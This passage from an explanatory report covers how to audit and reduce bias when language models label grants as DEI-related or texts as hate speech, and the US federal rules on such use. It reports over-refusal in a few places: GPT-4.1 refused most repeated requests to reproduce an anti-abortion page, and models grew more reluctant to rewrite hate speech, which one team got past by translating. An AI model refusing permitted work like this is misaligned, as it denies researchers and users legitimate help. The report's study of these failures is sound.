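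The percentages also make small changes look large. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the increase for Israel involved about four pages. The changes could also be due to random variation. The researchers made 100 separate requests for GPT-4.1 to repeat a page on anti-abortion movements, and it refused 75 times, although it had not refused in the regular runs. Dai and colleagues still conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased, but they could not measure the increase precisely because they had no set of 100 runs from before the change.

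This is a reason for someone labelling texts over several months to rerun a fixed set of test texts at intervals, running each text several times. Otherwise a change in the model could look like a change in the texts.

### Why the audits disagree

Each team chose its own cut-offs, and this choice alone can create or hide a bias. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* used the cut-off that gave each detector its best F1 score on a whole collection. With those cut-offs, eight of nine detectors wrongly flagged many texts about gay people, including the 508 that Perspective flagged. The paper did not find this problem in the original study's results, and it attributes the problem to its own cut-offs. The 508 wrong flags are therefore evidence about Perspective at one cut-off, and a website that chose a higher one would see fewer.

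Perspective had the opposite problem on ToxiGen. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones, but it missed 75% of the hateful statements because their scores were below the cut-off. Hartmann and colleagues found that most providers gave customers little guidance on choosing a cut-off.

The test texts differ just as much. Wang and Song found that most gaps between groups in wrong flags shrank when the test used identical sentences for every group, which suggests caution about the raw group rates in Hartmann and colleagues' audit. That audit's swap test is stronger evidence because it also keeps the rest of the sentence the same. But template sentences leave out most of the sarcasm and private references found in real comments.

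The audits also differ in how they define hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition, to see what definition the models would apply on their own. Sachdeva and Boudol's prompt defined it as hostile language aimed at people for their "perceived innate characteristics", which might exclude political groups. Leaving an attack on "woke people" unflagged could therefore count as a miss in one audit and as correct in another.

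The source of the reference labels can also change how detectors rank. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, OpenAI's newer moderation service came first on every measure when GPT-5-mini supplied the labels, but another detector, TweetHate, came first on texts labelled by people. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's service did well on the GPT-5-mini labels because the two OpenAI systems classify hate speech similarly.

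Differences between model versions explain some of the remaining disagreement, but no study ran the same test on both 2024 services and late-2026 models. The trend toward greater reluctance in more capable models comes from comparing models on the same test, so it is better evidence of change than a comparison between audits. The most recent group-by-group results come from four Chinese-made models and may not hold for American ones.

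### How far the results apply to DEI labels

The error rates above can't be used to estimate how often a model would wrongly label a grant as DEI, because a hate label depends on whether a text attacks people, while a DEI label depends on the text's subject or the policy it supports.

Good results on hate speech are especially weak evidence that a system can accurately judge whether text relates to DEI. Most of the systems that Fasching and Lelkes tested gave friendly sentences about groups a hate score close to zero. The same systems might still answer "yes" if asked whether those sentences related to DEI, because naming a group is much stronger evidence of a link to diversity than of hate. ChatGPT labelled a history of the Colfax Massacre as DEI without calling it hateful.

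Findings about under-flagging are even harder to apply to DEI labeling. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women because it treated them as personal dislike. That reasoning has no obvious equivalent when the text describes a women's history project, so the result does not predict whether Hy4 would apply a DEI label too rarely or too often.

The mechanism behind the wrong flags is more likely to carry over to grant sorting. Hartmann and colleagues showed that a group's name can raise a score when the rest of the sentence stays the same, and a model that sorts grants could react to names in the same way. Disagreement between systems probably carries over too, and may be worse, since "DEI" has no settled definition and no widely used test set like HateCheck. An agency would have to check both predictions on its own texts.

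Such a check would need to cover more majority groups than the hate speech audits do. ChatGPT labeled the restoration project on Albany's Dutch colonial past as DEI, and a test limited to minorities could not show whether ChatGPT treats Dutch, Black and Jewish history alike.

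## Reducing the bias and checking labels before acting on them

An agency whose chatbot flags harmless grants should change the prompt first, because a new prompt takes minutes to write and an afternoon to test. Retraining a classifier requires labelled data, and human review takes staff time for as long as the agency uses the tool. After each change, the agency reruns the chatbot on its sample and keeps the change if wrong flags fall and recall does not drop. If it tries twenty prompts, it needs a fresh sample to score the best one, which will have done well on the old sample partly by luck.

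### A quotation for each criterion

The sample codebook for DEI projects has three criteria: the project runs or campaigns for a program, the program aims to increase a group's participation, and the reason is that the group was excluded in the past. The prompt can ask the model to quote a passage from the project's description for each criterion, and to answer "Include" only if it finds passages for all three.

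This would probably have prevented some of ChatGPT's odder labels on the humanities grants. The whaling museum's use of the word "inclusive" slightly resembles the second criterion, but its plan for an exhibit around a whale skeleton meets neither of the other two.

A short program can easily catch invented evidence by checking that each passage appears word for word in the description. A person still has to check whether each passage supports the criterion, but reading three short passages takes much less time than reading an application.

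### Room for "cannot tell"

Short descriptions often leave out a fact that a criterion needs, so the prompt should also allow "cannot tell". Models don't use this answer reliably. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fail on unanswerable questions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which a model abstains because of the prompt's wording. It compares questions that allow only "True" or "False" with the same questions plus an "Unknown" option.

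A designer can make the same comparison by running the prompt with and without a "cannot tell" option. If a text gets the same firm label in every run without the option but gets "cannot tell" with it, someone should check whether a fact needed for the label is missing. If no fact is missing, the option may have caused the "cannot tell" answer.

The "cannot tell" option can also hide bias. Suppose the chatbot gives that answer for 25% of harmless grants that mention a group and 5% of the others. There will be fewer wrong flags, but holders of grants that mention a group will wait for a decision five times as often. The agency should report these answers separately for the two kinds of text. It should do the same for refusals, which can be just as uneven. Im and colleagues substantially reduced refusals to rewrite hate speech by translating the English text into Chinese and then translating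 the result back, but in a labelling job the translation could lose the wording that decides the label.

### Contrasting examples

Examples in a prompt often influence a model more than definitions do. The most useful examples come in pairs that share an identity term but have different labels. For instance, a history of Black nurses gets "Exclude", and a campaign for hiring targets for Black nurses gets "Include". Because "Black" appears in both, the model has to use the activity to tell them apart.

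Random examples rarely give this contrast. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests whether a model can replace human annotators, and one of its prompts contains four randomly chosen texts with their majority labels. If 5% of grants belong in the category, four random grants will include none from it about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and the prompt will then contain only examples of what to exclude.

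Two or three pairs lengthen the prompt only slightly, but the agency must remove them from the test sample. It should also vary the groups mentioned in the pairs. If every "Include" example is about Black nurses and every "Exclude" example is about Polish miners, the prompt will bias the model toward labeling text by the group it mentions, which is the problem the pairs were meant to fix.

### Several models or several prompts

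An agency can also run several models or prompts and take the majority label. If three models each get 20% of labels wrong and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If all three mislabel the same texts, the majority label is still wrong 20% of the time.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) cites earlier findings that different language models often make highly correlated errors. In Wang and Song's results, three of the four models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. A majority vote among those three would keep some of this bias when two of them miss the same sentence.

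Choosing the best model may work better than voting. When Wang and Song swapped the group named in hateful sentences, MiniMax changed its labels least often of the four models. It would be hard to improve on that result by adding the other three, and running all four would cost four times as much as running MiniMax alone.

The votes are still useful for finding texts whose labels are doubtful. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* uses disagreement between models as an imperfect sign that a text is ambiguous. An agency could have people read the texts on which the models disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, because errors shared by all the models will be among the texts on which they agree.

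### Retraining a classifier

The simplest way for someone training a classifier to reduce this bias is to add harmless examples that contain the affected terms. Counterfactual data augmentation doesn't require collecting new texts. It copies each training text that names a group, replaces the name with another group's and keeps the label.

Suppose one group's name appears in 12 abusive comments and 8 harmless ones, and another's appears in 1 abusive comment and 19 harmless ones. The share of abusive comments is 60% for the first name and 5% for the second. If each comment is copied with the other group's name swapped in, each name appears in 13 abusive and 27 harmless comments, so both shares are 32.5%. The classifier can no longer learn that one name is more suspicious than the other. But if only a tenth of all comments are abusive, both names still predict abuse, and the classifier could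 treat the groups alike while flagging too many harmless comments about either.

Some copies also get the wrong label, since "That's so straight" is not an insult. Copying only the harmless comments avoids most of these mistakes. In the example, the first name's share would fall to 31% and the second's to 4%, so part of the difference would remain. Garg and colleagues tried augmentation in 2018 but had more success with masking the terms and with penalizing a classifier for scoring swapped sentences differently.

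*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) introduced a more direct penalty. It first estimates how much each group name contributes to the classifier's score, by removing the name while varying the words around it. Training then minimizes a sum of two terms:

loss = classification error + α × sum of (contribution of each group name)²

A larger α penalizes the classifier more for relying on group names such as "Muslim" or "gay", so it has to use the rest of the sentence. The false positive rate on news articles containing group names fell greatly, and performance on ordinary test posts held steady or improved. The researchers assumed the news articles were harmless and did not have people label them. That assumption is reasonable for newspaper text, but such text is an easier test than heated forum posts. A *Reproducibility Report* (2021) on the method describes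 the weight moving from group names to dehumanizing and abusive language.

The penalty applies only to the names on a list, so it would not help with a dialect, or with a phrase such as "segregated school" that refers to a group without naming it. It also requires access to the model's training, which users of ChatGPT don't have.

### Masking identity terms

One way to reduce the bias is to replace identity terms such as "Black", "Jewish" or "women" with a placeholder before the model reads the text, so that the word cannot affect the label. However, this sometimes removes evidence needed to classify the text correctly.

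The invented agency's sample of 1,000 grants includes 340 that mention a group. The agency labels these 340 with and without the identity terms:

| | Full text | Terms masked |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in the category, flagged | 39 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Harmless grants, flagged | 180 of 300 | 54 of 300 |
| Recall | 97.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 18% |
| Precision | 18% | 31% |

Masking the terms prevents the same 126 wrong flags as deleting them, but it also loses 15 correct flags. These losses are predictable if the codebook covers only groups that have been excluded, because the masked text no longer shows which group is meant. For example, a campaign to recruit "[GROUP] nurses" could be for Black nurses or Dutch nurses.

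The remaining 54 wrong flags have other causes. The placeholder itself shows that the text is about some group, which may be enough for the model to flag it under a broad prompt. Other words, such as "Colfax Massacre", can also reveal which group it is.

Masking is more useful as a check than as a filter. The agency can label each grant with and without masking, then have someone read the 141 grants whose label changes. If the reader labels them all correctly, recall stays at 97.5%, the false positive rate is 18%, and precision rises to 42% (39 of 93). This requires a second run and reading about two-fifths of the grants that mention a group.

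### Correcting a total from a labelled sample

Some users need only an overall figure, such as the share of an agency's grants that promote a DEI policy. According to *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), even the most accurate model labels give biased estimates when researchers simply average them. A random sample labelled by people can correct the estimate without any change to the model.

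Suppose the agency has 8,000 grants in all and the chatbot flagged 2,000, or 25%. In the sample of 1,000, it flagged 24.1%, while careful judges put 5% in the category. The difference measures how far the chatbot overcounts:

corrected share = share flagged overall + (judges' share − share flagged) in the sample

= 25% + (5% − 24.1%) = 5.9%

The estimate is therefore about 470 grants, not 2,000. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning are both based on this idea. Baumann and colleagues point out that design-based supervised learning stays valid however biased the model is, as long as every text had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

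Replacing the chatbot's labels with the judges' labels for the sampled grants is not enough to correct the count. The sample would contribute 50 grants, but the other 7,000 would still contribute 1,759 flags, for a total of 1,809, almost four times the corrected figure.

A poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than the judges' labels alone. Here, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the agency reports the judges' 5%. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) addresses this by adjusting how much weight the model's labels get. With a weight of about 0.2, the agency's estimate would be 5.2%, with a margin of 1.2 points. A more accurate model's labels can be given more weight. If the model had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, giving its labels full weight would produce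 a margin of about 1 point. Achieving that margin without the model would take about 2,000 judged grants.

The same method has judges read a larger share of the texts on which the model's stated confidence is low, then weights the errors they find to correct for the uneven sampling. If judges read one in twenty texts in a group, each error they find there counts as twenty. If the model's stated confidence is often high on texts it mislabels, the sampling is less efficient, but the estimate is still valid.

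Design-based supervised learning can work well with a small sample of expert labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 labelling tasks and found little bias. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* reports that with only 25 expert labels, its confidence intervals contained the right answer more than 86% of the time, even on tasks where the model did badly, though this is still short of the usual 95%. Any mistakes in the expert labels also carry over into its results.

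*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recommends reporting a range when texts are ambiguous, instead of forcing a label on each one. Suppose the judges consider 40 of the 1,000 grants defensible either way, including 10 of the 50 they had put in the category. Counting none of the 40 in the category gives 4%, and counting all of them gives 8%. The range shows how much the total depends on the disputed cases.

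None of this corrects the label on an individual grant. Design-based supervised learning gives each text a value for use in the average:

value = model's label + (judges' label − model's label) / chance of selection

The second term applies only to texts in the sample. A wrongly flagged grant outside the sample keeps the chatbot's label of 1. If the grant had a 1 in 8 chance of selection and the judges did sample it, its value becomes 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.125 = −7. That value makes sense only as a correction for other wrong flags that nobody read. An agency could therefore publish an accurate total and still cancel wrongly flagged grants. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* lists the classification of individual documents as outside the method's scope.

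### How many labels to check

Before acting on individual labels, an agency needs to know how many of its flags are right. Suppose judges read 100 flagged grants, drawn at random, and find that 20 belong in the category. The estimated precision, the share of flags that are right, is 20%, but another sample could give a different figure. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. Reading 400 grants and finding the same share would narrow the interval to about 16–24%, roughly half the width. The first 100 are enough for many decisions, since most flags are wrong at either end of the wider range.

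To estimate how many grants the chatbot missed, the judges need to read a sample of those it did not flag. Suppose they read 300 and find none that belong in the category. If the true share were m, the chance of finding none would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 1%. The judges can therefore be fairly confident that no more than 1% of the unflagged grants belong in the category.

That 1% is a share of the unflagged grants, not of the category, so the chatbot could have missed up to 60 grants among the 6,000 it didn't flag. If 20% of its 2,000 flags are correct, it found 400 grants in the category, and its recall could be as low as 400 / 460, or 87%.

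These calculations fail if the sample is not random. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of abusive messages to chatbots, reports an audit in which a human checker found a precision of 16.4% for one sign of abuse, with an interval from 8.9% to 28.3%, close to the example. But the checker had taken the first rows of each file rather than a random sample. In one file, five of the seven correct flags were among the first 22 rows, too many to be chance, so the rows checked did not represent the rest.

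A checker who looks at the results every day and stops when they seem good enough will also get a misleading confidence interval, because the ordinary formulas assume a sample size fixed in advance. The simpler solution is to fix the sample size before starting, but *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* offers intervals that remain valid whenever the checker stops.

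An agency concerned about bias should draw separate samples, for example 100 flagged grants that mention a group and 100 that don't, because a single sample of 100 might include only a few grants that don't mention one.

### Reviewers who defer to the label

Agencies often promise that a person will review every flag, but this review does little to correct errors if the person mostly agrees with whatever the model wrote. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contrary information.

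Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of showing people labels suggested by GPT-4 on a task with no obvious right answers. They hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations, and only some of the workers saw the suggestions. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York discussions of Covid vaccination and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

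| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average F1 of GPT-4, scored against the majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Seconds per excerpt | 54 | 66–79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. It seemed far more accurate in one only because the people who supplied the reference labels had seen its answers. Its suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. The label "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

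Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster, although an extra question about the suggestions may account for some of the added time. Some of their agreement with the suggestions could be legitimate, since a suggestion may help a reader notice a theme they had missed. The workers were also not experts, and specialists might follow the suggestions less often. But an agency can't use the reviewed labels to tell legitimate agreement from deference, so the judges who supply its reference labels must work without seeing the model's answers.

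People also defer to AI when there is a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers controlled which figures were wrong. Participants who had to correct each error they found accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

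The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites this experiment, adds that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether reviewers are held accountable. Reading grant descriptions differs from reading emissions tables, so the effect may be larger or smaller for grant reviewers. The result about effort still suggests requiring reviewers to write a sentence of explanation whether they accept or reject a flag. If they can accept a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the form encourages them to accept it.

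The agency can also check whether its reviewers catch the chatbot's mistakes. Suppose people who judged the text without seeing the chatbot's labels found 80% of the flags wrong, but reviewers who saw the labels overruled only 10%. Out of every 100 flags, the reviewers let at least 70 wrong ones stand. In the humanities case, the court found no evidence of meaningful review.

An agency that can't afford to read the full application behind every flag should reduce the number of flags or postpone the decisions.

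### What US agencies must do

The main rules for US federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum (M-25-21) from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The office issued it on April 3, during the three days in which the humanities grant holders lost their funding, and gave agencies a year to document that they were following its safeguards. McMahon's ruling did not rely on this memo or on the March 2024 memo it replaced, which had set similar safeguards.

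The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, which means that the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to government programs and resources. Agencies must then follow seven practices:

- test the system before using it
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone who did not develop it
- monitor it for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights
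- train the people who use it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- take feedback from users and the public

An agency that uses a commercial chatbot must test it even if the model is secret. OMB tells agencies without access to the model to query the service and observe its answers. If a high-impact use does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop that use.

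OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact. The list doesn't name grants, but it includes decisions on critical federal benefits and the removal of protected speech. Cancelling grants for their viewpoint seems to meet the general definition, which covers effects on civil liberties. The memo doesn't cover word lists, because it excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. Fox's "Detection Codes" would therefore not need testing under the memo, but his ChatGPT prompt might.

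The memo is still in force. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, treated it as binding in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. OPM advises that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and justifies the decision from it. If the official repeats the AI's rationale without checking it against the application, OPM considers the use high-impact. OPM was writing about job applicants, but by the same reasoning, filling a spreadsheet with ChatGPT's rationales word for word would be high-impact.

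The principal-basis test gives agencies considerable discretion. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who objects that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not be subject to the safeguards. He notes that agencies have often decided a tool is not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision itself. The experiments on deference support his concern, because reviewers who believe they are judging independently may still be following the label.

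Agencies can also waive the safeguards. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses (FedScoop, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, 2026). Such a waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, including M-25-21, but critics told FedScoop that an official could easily argue around that limit.

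Agencies may also lack the records they need to explain a label later. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using a chatbot does not by itself create a federal record. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) dates the guidance to August 2026. Prompts and answers probably become records once an agency saves them in its own systems and uses them for official business. A prompt that exists only in an employee's ChatGPT history may not qualify, and agencies may destroy some AI records once they no longer need them. An agency that wants to explain its labels later should therefore keep its own logs rather than wait for a rule requiring them.

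### Notice, reasons and appeal

OMB's 2025 AI memo kept most of the earlier one, including its definition of AI, much of its structure and the duty to stop using systems that don't comply (Friedler and Selbst, 2025, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*). But OMB removed the requirements to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and to let people opt out. It also dropped the words "equity" and "bias". The new memo covers only discrimination that is already unlawful, whereas the old one also covered harmful bias that broke no law.

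The appeal that OMB kept is hard to use without notice. The letters to the humanities grant holders did not mention DEI or AI, so the recipients had no label to dispute. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so a grant holder could not sue merely because an agency had skipped a test.

With useful notice, the grant holder would learn that a model had labelled the project and what label it gave. Useful reasons would include the criterion and the quoted passage. With those, the whaling museum could have disputed ChatGPT's reading of "inclusive". An appeal lets someone with the authority to change the outcome read the full application, ideally before the money stops.

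Friedler and Selbst describe a questionnaire that Canadian agencies fill out before using an automated system. The answers produce a risk score, and higher scores bring stricter requirements for matters such as notice, explanation and human oversight. Agencies must publish the completed assessments. One weakness is that an agency can lower its score by offsetting one risk with safeguards against another.

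Appeals can't replace sampling. If 1,600 of an agency's 2,000 flags are wrong, and 200 grant holders appeal and all win, the other 1,400 harmless grants remain flagged. People with time, money or lawyers are more likely to appeal, so their success rate can't be used to estimate the error rate for everyone else. Appeals also don't uncover grants that the model should have flagged but didn't, because nobody appeals a missing flag.

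### A checklist for a finished job

Anyone who receives a spreadsheet of labels can ask the following questions. If nobody can answer the first four, the spreadsheet is useful at most as a list of texts to read.

- Does the prompt define the category in terms that a critic could apply to the same text?
- Did people label a random sample, flagged and unflagged, without seeing the model's answers?
- What share of the flags was right, and how wide is the margin of error?
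- How often did the model flag harmless texts that mention a group, compared with harmless texts that don't?
- How many labels changed when only the identity term changed, and how many changed when nothing did?
- Can each flag be traced to a passage that supports it?
- How often did reviewers overrule the model, and does that match the share of wrong flags in the sample?
- Did anyone save the prompt, the model version and the raw answers?
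- Can the people affected learn of the label, read the reason for it and reach someone who can reverse it?
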